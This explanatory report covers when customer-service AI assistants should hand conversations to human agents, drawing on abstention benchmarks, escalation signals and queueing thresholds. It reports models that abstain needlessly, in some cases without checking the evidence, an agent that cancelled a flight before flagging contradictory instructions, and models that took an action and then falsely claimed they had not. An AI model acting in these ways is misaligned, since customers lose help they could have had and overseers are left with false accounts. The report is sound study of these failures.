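| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
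| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen, because its predictions improved but it also handed over less often. Qwen needed both the costs and enough reasoning to work out what they implied.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a handover. Qwen then chose correctly in about 100 per cent of cases, even on the film ratings, which they had left out of the training.

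Without the signal, the model chose correctly in about 84 per cent of cases. It still did the arithmetic properly, but it invented an accuracy figure, typically between 75 and 85 per cent. The 84 per cent overstates how well it chooses when errors are less costly. When an error costs 50 times as much as a handover, the threshold for answering is 98 per cent, so any invented figure in that range leads to a handover, which is usually right. At a cost ratio of 4, close to the retailer's ratio of 5, the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning taught the model how to use an accuracy figure, but the retailer would still have to supply one.

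The experiment can't show how these models would handle a service conversation. Each case required a single yes-or-no prediction, with no customer to question, no order to look up and nothing that changed between messages. The researchers also counted the recorded human decision as correct, but human agents in customer service make mistakes.

Other tests suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on writing the threshold into the assistant's instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a case study where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing and an abstention earned *t* points. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. Four leading models abstained more as *t* rose. But when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, they all scored less than they would have by never answering, because the share of their answers that were right was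 below *t*.

Just telling a model what to say when it abstains can also make it abstain more often, whatever the threshold. The paper cites studies that got better results by collecting a confidence figure and applying the threshold afterwards. The retailer could do this with ordinary software that compares the figure with 0.7.

### From too little abstention to too much

Until recently, research on abstention mostly found that models answered when they shouldn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 with no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. An assistant faces the same difficulty when a customer with three open orders asks, "When will it arrive?"

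Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the versions without it. Their reasoning often included a remark that something was missing, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not report it. A firm may therefore find doubts in a model's reasoning that are missing from its answer, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting doubts in the reasoning also produced more false alarms. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, with little increase in needless abstention.

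The models in AbstentionBench are now old, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found part of the same pattern in the GPT-5.4 family. When tested on instructions for robots, larger and smaller models abstained about equally often, and models abstained less often when they reasoned more.

Some newer models instead abstain too often. In *FinCutBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got 53.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions about recent financial events right when it had to choose an answer. When "I don't know" was an option, it abstained 96.4 per cent of the time, and 98.4 per cent of its remaining answers were right. A retailer with a threshold of 0.7 would want many of these questions to go to a person. But by abstaining, the model also gave up correct answers to about half the questions, although some of those would have been lucky guesses.

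*EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images and found that most abstained when the evidence was insufficient. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8 per cent of runs on questions that required it to recognise something, mostly without opening an image. This is like a shop's AI assistant handing a delivery question to a human agent without looking up the order.

A model that often abstains may do so whether or not it can answer correctly. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. When the correct option was available, abstention rates ranged from zero to 63 per cent across the models. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra,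 at about 11 points each. In a deployed assistant, this kind of caution would mostly add unnecessary handovers.

### Knowing when to stop or ask

An assistant that can issue refunds or change bookings has to recognise a problem before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the model should act. The other is almost identical but contains a reason to refuse or ask a question. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

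The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent. On average, models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1 per cent of those they should not have done. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool, with 67 per cent of pairs right, and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted, with 28 per cent. The boots dispute involves conflicting evidence, since the customer's photographs contradict the warehouse's note.

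In tasks where the problem appeared only partway through, 74 per cent of the failures happened after the model had seen it. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking were contradictory. In 2.6 per cent of the tasks that called for restraint, a model took the action and then claimed that it hadn't. A human agent who took over at that point would start from a false account of what had happened.

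Holding back is only useful if the model then asks for the right thing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 coding and database tasks. A simulated human could supply them, but only in reply to a specific question. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the facts and 39.3 per cent when it had to ask for them. Its questions covered 61 per cent of the gaps, compared with 23 per cent for GPT-5.4. Training that rewarded relevant questions and penalised needless ones improved a smaller model on both counts, and the gains carried over between coding and database work.

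### Do customer service benchmarks score handovers?

The best-known customer service benchmarks mainly measure whether the assistant completes the task. In *τ-Knowledge*, by Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), assistants at a simulated bank have to find the right rules among about 700 documents and make the correct changes to customers' accounts. The best model completed 25.5 per cent of the tasks in early 2026. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page showed Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3 per cent, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7 per cent. A bank using either model would need a lot of handovers, but the scores don't show whether the model would hand over the right conversations.

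Service tasks are harder for assistants by voice than by text. According to *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of a set of these tasks by text, while voice assistants completed 31 to 51 per cent in clean audio and 26 to 38 per cent with background noise and varied accents. A firm that uses the same handover threshold for text and phone should therefore expect far more handovers by phone.

A few tests score the handover itself. In one check by Mazza and Levi, the assistant passes if its last reply made a handover when the conversation warranted one, and didn't otherwise. This catches both missed and needless handovers. But the check counts a support ticket as a handover, and because it covers only the last reply, it can't detect that a handover came five messages late.

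*MM-tau-p²* (2026) accepts a transfer only if the customer needs something the assistant has no power to do. It counts a transfer as a failure if the assistant made it because it couldn't find a solution. This rule discourages needless handovers, but it also penalises an assistant for passing on a problem it would probably have got wrong, even though a transfer is the right choice under the cost calculation. The language model that did the grading applied the rule inconsistently, sometimes accepting a transfer as necessary because the assistant had tried several steps and failed.

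*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports the most encouraging results, for an assistant that questions customers and directs them to the right team. More than 90 per cent of its handovers were warranted, and it handed over more than 90 per cent of the conversations that it should have. The assistant's developers ran the tests themselves, partly on invented scenarios. Its job is also narrow, which makes it easier than handling any question a customer might bring.

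Simulated customers are another weakness. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds them unreliable stand-ins for real people in τ-bench, and *J-tau* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks are still impossible to solve. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, simulated callers accept or refuse a transfer according to a script and hang up once it begins. The test therefore can't measure whether a real caller would have wanted the transfer, or whether the human agent could have helped.

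## Which signs during a conversation show that it should be handed over?

After every message, an assistant can try to solve the problem, ask a question or hand over. Another turn gives it more information but takes more of the customer's time and patience. Mathematicians call this a stopping problem, because the assistant has to decide when to stop trying. The most useful signs appear early and help distinguish the conversations that a person would handle better than the assistant.

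### When is another attempt worth it?

Suppose a customer of the retailer from the cost example can't get a discount code to work. The assistant can solve 80 per cent of such problems, and each fix it suggests for a solvable problem has a 50 per cent chance of working. The customer says straight away whether it worked. The first fix therefore has a 40 per cent chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the assistant can't solve the problem at all, so the chance falls to 33 per cent for a second fix and 25 per cent for a third.

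A handover costs $12, including the human agent's occasional mistakes. Suppose the first attempt uses up $1 worth of the customer's time and patience, the second $2 and the third $4, as she gets more annoyed.

| Attempts before a handover | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $12.00 |
| One | $8.20 |
| Two | $7.00 |
| Three | $7.40 |

The second attempt has a one in three chance of avoiding a $12 handover, so it is worth $4 and costs $2. The third has a one in four chance, so it is worth $3 but costs $4, and the assistant should therefore hand over after two failures. If the chance of success stayed at 40 per cent after each failure, the third attempt would be worth $4.80 and the assistant should make it.

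A clarifying question also uses up a turn, so it is only worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does next. The assistant can sometimes ask a human agent instead of the customer. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The assistant privately asks a human agent what to do, offering possible answers and a default in case nobody replies in time, and then finishes the task itself.

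Shaikh works out a general rule for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one while it is still writing. If the model only compares handing over now with finishing the job, it should hand over when its chance of success is below

1 − h − c_l / c_w + (cost of the remaining steps) / c_w

in the notation of the cost example. The first three terms give the retailer's threshold of 0.7. If finishing would take three more turns at $2 each, the threshold rises by 6/40 to 0.85, because carrying on has become more expensive.

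This rule can hand over too readily because it ignores what the next step might reveal. In Shaikh's simulation, it handed over 68 per cent of the problems, most of them after a single token, and 93.4 per cent of the final answers were right. The best rule works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of the information each step would add. It handed over 40 per cent of the problems, and 96.0 per cent of the final answers were right, at a lower cost. Its threshold stayed below 0.1 until the final step, then jumped to 0.75 because no further information could arrive.

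That simulation assigned a very small penalty to each step. When Shaikh made the penalty ten times larger, the best rule was to hand over at the start. A turn of conversation carries a far larger penalty than a token but also provides more information, so a firm can't copy either rule and has to estimate the penalty and the information gained per turn from its own records.

In Shaikh's test on real coding problems, the model's estimate at the start of an answer separated eventual successes from failures hardly better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.51. The score reached 0.76 only by the end, so an early handover rests on weaker evidence than a late one. The larger model also solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the smaller one failed, so a sign that the assistant will fail doesn't show that someone else will succeed.

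### Learning the signs from labelled chats

Before language models were used for this work, researchers trained smaller networks to detect when to hand over a conversation, a task they called machine-human chatting handoff. For *Time to Transfer*, Liu and colleagues collected 3,500 dialogues about clothing and 4,000 about make-up from Taobao's chatbots. Five experts labelled every message from both chatbot and customer as normal or transferable. They chose "transferable" when the customer asked for a person, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion. They could also choose it when either side repeated itself, even in different words. About 19 per cent of the messages got this label, or roughly two per dialogue.

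The DAMI model processes a dialogue in order and estimates the probability that each message is transferable. It detects difficult language, such as rare words and long messages, and scores the emotion in each message. It also compares each message with all the earlier ones to detect when a customer asks the same thing again or the chatbot repeats itself. A final component accounts for how the conversation has gone so far.

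Liu and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is out of 100 and combines the share of flagged messages that were transferable with the share of transferable messages that the model flagged. DAMI scored 67 on clothing and 69 on make-up, while the best earlier model scored 62 on both. Repetition was a more informative sign than emotion in these chats, since removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered DAMI's score by 3.5 points on clothing and 5.5 on make-up, while removing the emotion score lowered it by 1.1 and 3.6.

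DAMI did better under the scoring rule that gives partial credit for near misses. With a tolerance of *T* = 1, it scored 73 on clothing and 72 on make-up, and with *T* = 3, it scored 86 and 84. But this rule does not always penalize a late handover, because it matches each handover the model predicts with the nearest transferable message and averages the credit. In one clothing dialogue, the experts marked messages 7, 9 and 12 as transferable. A model that flagged only message 12 would get full marks, although the customer had been stuck for five messages.

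Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff and Service Satisfaction*, trained one network to predict both which messages should prompt a handover and the customer's final rating. They reasoned that both depend on how satisfied the customer is during the conversation. For the handover prediction, the network takes information about satisfaction only from the customer's own messages. On two more sets of Taobao dialogues, its F1 score was 69 for clothes and 66 for make-up, compared with 67 and 61 for DAMI.

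They also found that the transferable messages tended to come later in conversations with low ratings. This doesn't prove that a late handover causes a low rating, because a problem the chatbot never solved would produce both complaints near the end and a low rating.

A third group, Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), drew a diagram of what influences a handover in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* and concluded that earlier models had left out the customer's state and the cost of labour. They added a running estimate of the customer's mood, which gives recent messages more weight and makes a handover more likely when the mood is negative. They also added a penalty for predicting handovers, to account for the cost of staff. The two additions together raised the joint model's F1 score by about one point and its score under the tolerant rule by about four.

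The evidence on cost is weaker. When Zhong and colleagues added the penalty to DAMI, needless handovers fell from 59 to 53 per cent of the model's errors on the clothing data. A model could also lower that share by missing more handovers, so the figure doesn't show how much staff time a shop would save. The penalty isn't tied to actual wages or waiting times. The data came from recorded chats, so despite the word "causal" in the paper's title, they couldn't show what a handover would have changed.

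### Counters and fixed rules

A language model can now assess a whole conversation without being trained on thousands of labelled messages. Several designs from 2026 use a language model to interpret what the customer wants and leave part of the handover decision to ordinary software.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer service system in which a language model proposes an answer, a clarifying question or a handover. Separate software counts the clarifying questions and the customer's requests for a person, limits how long the assistant can keep asking, and decides whether a handover is appropriate. The counts reset when the customer changes the subject, so questions about a login problem aren't counted when the customer later asks about a refund.

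Wu and colleagues don't publish the limits they use. Reviewers judged 89.5 per cent of the new system's sampled conversations correct, compared with 79.0 per cent for its predecessor. That comparison covers the whole system, including how it finds and uses help articles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the handover rules.

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes a rule for an airline assistant. The assistant may ask at most two questions in a row to establish the same fact. If the customer answers "I don't know" twice, the assistant must stop asking and offer options such as a transfer to a person, a code sent to the contact details on file, or a search by name and date. The customer can then choose another way to solve the problem before taking up a human agent's time.

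Rules like these are more dependable in software than in the model's instructions, which the model might not follow. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026), a fixed check stops the assistant from repeating an action immediately after it fails. The assistant must first ask the customer a question, however confident it is that it has enough information.

Mazza and Levi treat a handover as due once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in the same words or different ones. A message that adds a new question, condition or piece of information doesn't count. Repeated requests are harder to count than questions, because somebody has to decide whether two messages mean the same thing. For example, "Where is my parcel?" followed by "Has it left the warehouse?" might be a repetition or a new question.

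Mazza and Levi tested whether models could judge if the assistant's last reply in each of 286 dialogues followed the handover rule. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, was right 56 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing because about half of the replies were correct. The same model reached 82 per cent when they split the rule into simpler questions and used software to combine the answers. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, reached 89 per cent with extended reasoning and the undivided rule. That still leaves 11 per cent of cases wrong, so a firm should test its counter before relying on it.

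### How early the signs appear and how they mislead

The first message can make it clear that a request is outside the assistant's authority. If only staff may decide disputed deductions, the boots customer needs a person as soon as she disputes one. In other cases the limit becomes clear later, for example when the assistant looks up an order and finds that the refund is larger than it may approve.

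This sign is rarely misleading if the firm's rules are accurate and the assistant has understood the request. The main danger is an ambiguous request. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that "I need to change my trip" could trigger the wrong policy when the assistant should have asked what the customer meant. It also notes that problems with check-in or access may need a person for safety reasons, even if a help article covers them.

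Firms should record cases where the assistant lacks authority separately from cases where it is uncertain. Shahid and colleagues have the assistant give a reason when it abstains, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority. If most handovers come from conflicting policies, rewriting the policies may help more than changing the handover threshold.

Failed tool calls, such as an order search that returns nothing, can occur before the customer notices a problem. A single failure is weak evidence that a handover is needed, because the customer may have mistyped the order number or the system may be down briefly. Under the instructions in *CAPO* (2026), the assistant should ask the customer for clarification after a failed call, and request a human agent only if no permitted combination of actions can complete the task. A second failure with a corrected order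 number is stronger evidence, but if the order system is down, the human agent may be unable to help either.

An assistant can't detect repetition until the customer's second message, and under a three-times rule she gets at least two unhelpful answers before the handover. That was about the right time in the discount example, but it would be too late for someone locked out of a rented flat at night. Repetition is a false alarm when the customer has added a detail that lets the assistant solve the problem. It also misses customers who leave after one bad answer.

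Negative emotion usually comes after the failure that caused it. In an example from Liu, Song and colleagues, a customer asks which make-up suits her dull skin, and the chatbot tells her to order something and see. Experts marked that reply as transferable, and the first negative message came straight after it. A system that waits for anger will therefore tend to act at least one message late. Wang and colleagues found that chats at Alibaba had often already deteriorated by the time software escalated them because of emotion.

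Emotion can be a misleading sign of whether a handover is needed. A customer may be furious with the courier while the assistant is arranging a replacement without trouble. Other customers are frustrated but stay polite. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024) gives the example of someone who can only come after 6 p.m. because of work but is offered the next free slot anyway. Nothing they write is openly negative, so software that looks for negative language often misses the problem. On one company's conversations, established tools for detecting sentiment, emotion and dialogue breakdowns were mostly inadequate for finding frustration.

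An explicit request for a person is the easiest sign to recognise, and it can come at any point. Someone who distrusts chatbots may ask in the first message. The clothing customer whose dialogue had signs at messages 7, 9 and 12 didn't ask until message 12. The request is good evidence of what the customer wants but weaker evidence that the assistant can't solve the problem.

Shi and colleagues treat a customer's request for a person as very weak evidence for a handover in their simulated bank. If the assistant can handle the problem, it must offer help first and may transfer the customer only after she has asked four times. That rule limits needless handovers in a benchmark, but real customers lose patience. If the discount customer asks for a person at the start and refusing her raises the cost of the first attempt from $1 to $7, the expected cost of two attempts rises from $7 to $13. Handing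 over at once costs $12, so the assistant should do that instead.

How often each sign misleads depends on the firm's assistant, customers and rules. A firm can estimate its own error rates by recording which sign triggered each handover and asking the human agent whether the assistant could have finished the job. It also needs to check some conversations where no sign appeared, to find any that should have been handed over.

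### Are human labels a sound target?

The experts who labelled the Taobao chats agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.92 for clothing and 0.89 for make-up. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. These scores show that the experts applied the same definition consistently, but not that handing over at the messages they marked would have been worthwhile.

The experts labelled each message without considering whether a handover there would be early or late. They marked at least one message as transferable in 92 per cent of the clothing dialogues, so a shop that handed over at the first such message would have sent nearly all of them to a human agent. The chatbot might have answered some of these customers one message later.

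Labelling each message separately also doesn't suit the handover decision well. In the clothing dialogue where the customer was stuck from message 7, message 10 was a chatbot reply telling her to type "manual" if her problem wasn't solved. The experts labelled that reply normal, so DAMI's score dropped when it flagged the message, even though a handover was already overdue.

Labels also go out of date when the assistant improves. According to *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, a new version of a deployed assistant resolved a group of conversations that the old version had escalated. These made up about 3 per cent of all traffic. A model trained to imitate the old handovers would keep handing such conversations to a human agent.

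Human agents can provide more useful labels after a handover. In the system that Wu and colleagues describe, the agent sees the assistant's attempted answer and the help articles it found, and can mark the article that would have solved the problem. The firm then knows whether to improve the search, the rules or the model's choice. However, these labels don't cover conversations that should have been handed over but weren't.

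A better target would be how much a handover changes the outcome. For borderline conversations, a firm could choose at random between handing over now and letting the assistant try once more, then compare repeat contacts, staff time and customers lost. It would have to exclude cases where a delay could do serious harm. The firm would also learn which signs identify customers whom a human agent can help, which it can't learn from labels on recorded chats.

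## How should the threshold change when human agents are busy?

When every human agent is busy, each handover makes other customers wait, so the assistant should keep some conversations that it would hand over on a quiet day.

### How a few more handovers become a long wait

Suppose a retailer's assistant deals with 1,000 conversations an hour and hands over 20 per cent of them. The retailer has 40 human agents who can each finish six conversations an hour, so together they can handle 240 and receive 200. If the handover rate rises to 23 per cent, they receive 230, still fewer than they can handle, but the average wait rises from 17 seconds to 4 minutes and 17 seconds.

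These figures come from the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. If *N* agents each finish *μ* conversations an hour and *λ* handovers arrive, the average wait in hours is

*W* = *C* / (*Nμ* − *λ*)

where *C* is the chance that a customer finds every agent busy. To find *C*, let *a* = *λ*/*μ*, the average number of agents at work. Then

*C* = *A* / (*A* + 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)!), with *A* = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*).

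At a handover rate of 20 per cent, *C* is 0.19 and the agents have room for 40 more conversations an hour, so the average wait is 0.19/40 of an hour, or about 17 seconds. At 23 per cent, *C* is 0.71 and they have room for only 10 more, so the average wait is 0.71/10 of an hour, or just over 4 minutes. At 24 per cent they have no room left, and the queue keeps growing for as long as the rush lasts.

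The formula assumes that customers arrive at random, that conversations vary widely in length and that nobody hangs up. Real customers do hang up, which shortens the wait for everyone else and hides part of the problem. The result is also a long-run average, which the queue would take hours to reach at 23 per cent, so a firm can't judge a new threshold by the first twenty minutes.

### What a handover costs other customers

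The table shows the total waiting time that one more handover an hour adds for everyone in the queue. The last column subtracts the cost of that waiting, at 10 cents per minute of a customer's time, from the retailer's usual threshold of 0.7.

| Handover rate | Average wait | Waiting added by one more handover | Cost of that waiting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 sec | 5 min | $0.48 | 0.69 |
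| 21% | 38 sec | 11 min | $1.12 | 0.67 |
| 22% | 1 min 28 sec | 31 min | $3.06 | 0.62 |
| 23% | 4 min 17 sec | 138 min | $13.81 | 0.35 |

At 23 per cent, the customer who joins the queue waits about four of those 138 minutes herself, and other customers wait the rest. If *d* is the cost of the added waiting, the assistant should hand over when

*p* < 1 − *h* − (*c_l* + *d*) / *c_w*.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) calls *d* the shadow price of capacity. A shadow price is the value of a scarce resource that nobody buys or sells directly, in this case a place in the queue. This price depends on how many people are waiting, so it can change from minute to minute while wages stay the same.

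The retailer needs a threshold that suits the queue it produces. If the retailer responded to a handover rate of 23 per cent by setting its threshold at 0.35, handovers would fall sharply and the queue that justified so low a threshold would disappear. Suppose a threshold of 0.70 leads to a handover rate of 23 per cent, and each cut of 0.02 lowers the rate by one percentage point. If the retailer acts early, it needs only a small cut, to between 0.66 and 0.67. The assistant then hands over just over 21 per cent of conversations, and the average wait is less than a minute.

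The table also assumes that the retailer pays $8 for every conversation a person handles, as it might with an outside contractor. If it employs its agents by the shift, it pays the same wages either way, and a handover adds only delay. The threshold is then 0.89 at a handover rate of 20 per cent and 0.55 at 23 per cent. When agents are idle and have no other work, the threshold should be close to 0.9, the agents' own accuracy, so the assistant should hand over more conversations in quiet hours.

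### Which queue is busy?

Research on gatekeepers began with the simpler question of how often they should refer problems to a specialist. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) assume that a gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems. They work out the best referral rate for the firm from the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by a specialist.

*Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2020) explains that the best handover rate depends on the cost of a failed attempt and on how complex customers' problems are. After a confusing price change, for example, the retailer's customers would ask harder questions, so the assistant should hand over more of them, even at the same threshold. The best rate also depends on the gatekeeper's ability, so it should fall when the retailer installs a better assistant.

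A firm often can't see how hard each problem was. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate may then not produce the best decisions, and that the firm may also need to reward the number of customers served. According to Dada and colleagues, Shumsky and Pinker's model doesn't adjust referrals to congestion because they were mainly interested in pay, which usually doesn't change with the queue during a shift.

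Dada and colleagues add two kinds of congestion. Customers may be waiting for the gatekeeper, and the experts who take transfers may be busy. After each failed attempt, the gatekeeper can try again, make a warm transfer or make a cold one. Dada and colleagues prove that the two kinds of congestion have opposite effects:

- if the gatekeeper should try again while another customer is waiting, it should also try again when nobody is
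- if the gatekeeper should try again while an expert is free, it should also try again when none is.

The gatekeeper therefore has reason to transfer sooner when people are waiting for it, and later when they are waiting for the experts.

Both kinds of congestion also make warm transfers less attractive. Suppose an introduction takes a human gatekeeper three minutes, and a warm transfer saves the expert $6 worth of time. In the basic model there is no waiting room, so a customer who arrives while the gatekeeper is tied up leaves. Compared with a cold transfer, a warm one then costs the gatekeeper

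*τ* − 1 + (1/*a* if no expert is free) + (1/*q* if another customer has arrived)

minutes of productive time. Here *τ* is the length of the introduction, *a* is the chance that an expert is free in a given minute, and *q* is the chance that a new customer arrives. If *a* and *q* are both one half, the warm transfer costs two minutes when an expert is free and no customer has arrived, four when one of these fails, and six when both do. If the gatekeeper's time is worth $2 a minute, the warm transfer is worthwhile only in the first case.

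Dada and colleagues added a waiting room with six places and found that a simple rule worked almost as well as the best one. Under this rule, once the waiting room is half full, the gatekeeper transfers customers whose first attempt has failed.

Field evidence suggests that human gatekeepers respond to their own workload. Freeman and colleagues studied midwives, who can attend a birth themselves or refer the mother to a doctor. *Gatekeepers at Work* reports that midwives with more patients gave fewer epidurals to mothers with straightforward needs and referred more of the complex cases.

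An assistant has practically no queue of its own, so it never needs to pass on one customer to serve the next. Only the queue for human agents should affect its threshold, and a longer queue is always a reason to hand over less. A firm that copied busy human gatekeepers, who pass people on to clear their own queues, would have its assistant hand over more when it should hand over less.

Dada and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should make every attempt its developers have programmed and then make a cold transfer. That follows from assuming that the chatbot's time has no value. But the customer's time does, and the discount example showed that a third attempt is sometimes not worth making. Their chatbot's decision to transfer also doesn't depend on how busy the experts are.

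### How quickly should the threshold fall?

Saketos and colleagues calculate the threshold for each length of queue. In their experiments, an error costs 1 unit, a human review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35 per cent chance of finishing a case in each round, and the queue holds at most eight. For the last decision before the system closes, their formulas give these thresholds:

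| Cases already waiting | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.09 |
| 8 | No handover possible |

Earlier in the day, the burden of adding a case to the experts' queue also depends on the cases still to come. Faster experts raise the threshold because each new case delays the others less. In most of the experiments with limited expert capacity, the method that accounted for the queue did far better than methods that ignored it. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when the experts could finish every case before the next one arrived.

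A firm may not know how many customers will arrive or how many agents will be at work. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that needs neither figure. They study content moderation, where an AI system decides at once whether to keep or remove a post and may also send it to a human reviewer. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts for each reviewer. The rule sends a post for review when

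*β* × (expected harm per period) × (how long the post will matter) ≥ number of similar posts waiting.

The parameter *β* sets how much weight the expected harm from relying on the AI system's decision gets relative to delay. The platform uses the length of the queue as the penalty for handing a conversation to a human agent, so it doesn't have to forecast demand.

For the retailer, this would mean handing over when (1 − *p*) × $40 is at least a set amount, say $2, times the number of similar customers waiting. The threshold would be 0.9 with two customers waiting, 0.75 with five and 0.5 with ten. These figures leave out human mistakes and wages, because Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right and that delay is the only drawback of a review.

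They also show why simpler policies fail. Suppose one post arrives in every period and a single reviewer finishes a review in half the periods. If the system never asks for help, the AI's mistakes go uncorrected for as long as each post matters. If it sends every post to the reviewer, the queue grows until most reviews come too late to be useful. In both cases, the shortfall compared with an ideal policy grows in proportion to how long posts matter. Under the proposed rule, it grows only with the square root of that time, so making posts matter a hundred times longer multiplies the shortfall by about ten. A fixed threshold can do as badly as never asking, because every post might narrowly miss being sent for review.

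When human agents are busy, the retailer should send them the cases with the largest expected losses first. Moderation systems often send reviewers the posts the AI finds borderline, but a borderline case may matter very little. If the assistant has a 75 per cent chance of being right about a $400 refund, the expected loss is $100. If it has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a $5 query, the expected loss is $2. The refund should go to a person first, although the assistant is more confident about it.

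Unlike a post awaiting moderation, a customer waiting for an agent dislikes the delay and may leave. The retailer should therefore probably give each person in the queue more weight than a moderation team would give each post, although a post may do harm while it waits.

### When the assistant becomes less reliable

The assistant often becomes less accurate during a rush. If a courier goes on strike, more customers write in, and the assistant's usual answers about deliveries are wrong. Wang and Rachev model this combination. Tasks arrive at random, and the AI system gives each one a risk score. The system's reliability switches between a stable state and one or more worse states, in which the same score means a higher expected loss. A fixed team of reviewers handles whatever the system passes on.

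Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold on the probability of being right should fall as the backlog grows. They also find that it should rise when reliability gets worse, but only under an extra assumption. Their paper sets the threshold on risk instead, so the directions are reversed here.

Wang and Rachev need the assumption because a drop in reliability has two effects. Each conversation becomes riskier to keep, which is a reason to hand over more. But if the trouble is likely to last, many more risky conversations will arrive, so places in the queue become more valuable, which is a reason to save them. Wang and Rachev assume that the first effect is at least as large as the second for every risk score and queue length.

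This condition is hard to meet. In the paper's simulation, an automated decision costs 50*s*² in the stable state and 100*s*² in the bad one, where *s* is the risk score. For a task with almost no risk, the two costs are almost the same, so the condition holds only if places in the queue become no more valuable when the system gets worse, which seems unlikely. The threshold in the simulation still moved in the expected direction, so the rule may be sound in more cases than the proof covers. A retailer facing a long strike should still check whether it is using up its agents' time on mild cases on the first day.

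The simulation compared three policies.

| Policy | Average cost | Severe errors | Tasks with reviewers or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
| Responds to the backlog only | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Responds to backlog and reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

Almost all the savings came from responding to the backlog. Responding to reliability as well saved little more money but nearly halved the severe errors. The ranking of the policies is more believable than the size of the savings, because the fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It left the five reviewers nearly idle, with an average of 0.22 tasks among them, while the AI system made serious mistakes, so a fixed threshold that passed on more work would surely have done better. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, although five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each can handle only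 6.

The most useful result for planning is a limit on what any threshold can achieve. Suppose the retailer decides that some conversations are too risky for the assistant to keep, however long the queue. In normal times there are 180 of these an hour, and when the assistant is unreliable there are 400. If it is unreliable 20 per cent of the time, the average is

0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 400 = 224

an hour, which is below the agents' capacity of 240. If it is unreliable 30 per cent of the time, the average is 246. Wang and Rachev prove that above capacity, every policy must either let the queue grow without limit or keep conversations that are too risky. The retailer then has to hire more people, take on less work or fix the assistant.

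Keeping average arrivals below the limit doesn't guarantee a short wait. In a bad hour, 400 customers arrive but agents can take only 240, so 160 are still waiting when the hour ends.

### Learning while the queue moves

All these rules require an estimate of how often the assistant succeeds. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a system that has to learn this rate for each type of request while it controls the queues. It also learns how quickly a human agent handles each type.

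They reverse the usual costs. The firm has already paid for its human agent, and using the chatbot costs money. For each new request, the system switches the chatbot on if

*r* × (estimated success rate) × (similar requests waiting) ≥ *V*

where *r* is the penalty for leaving such a request unfinished and *V* is how much weight the firm gives to the chatbot's cost. Otherwise, the request goes straight to the human queue. The assistant therefore passes on everything when the queue is short and tries to solve more itself as the queue grows, which is the same direction as in the other models.

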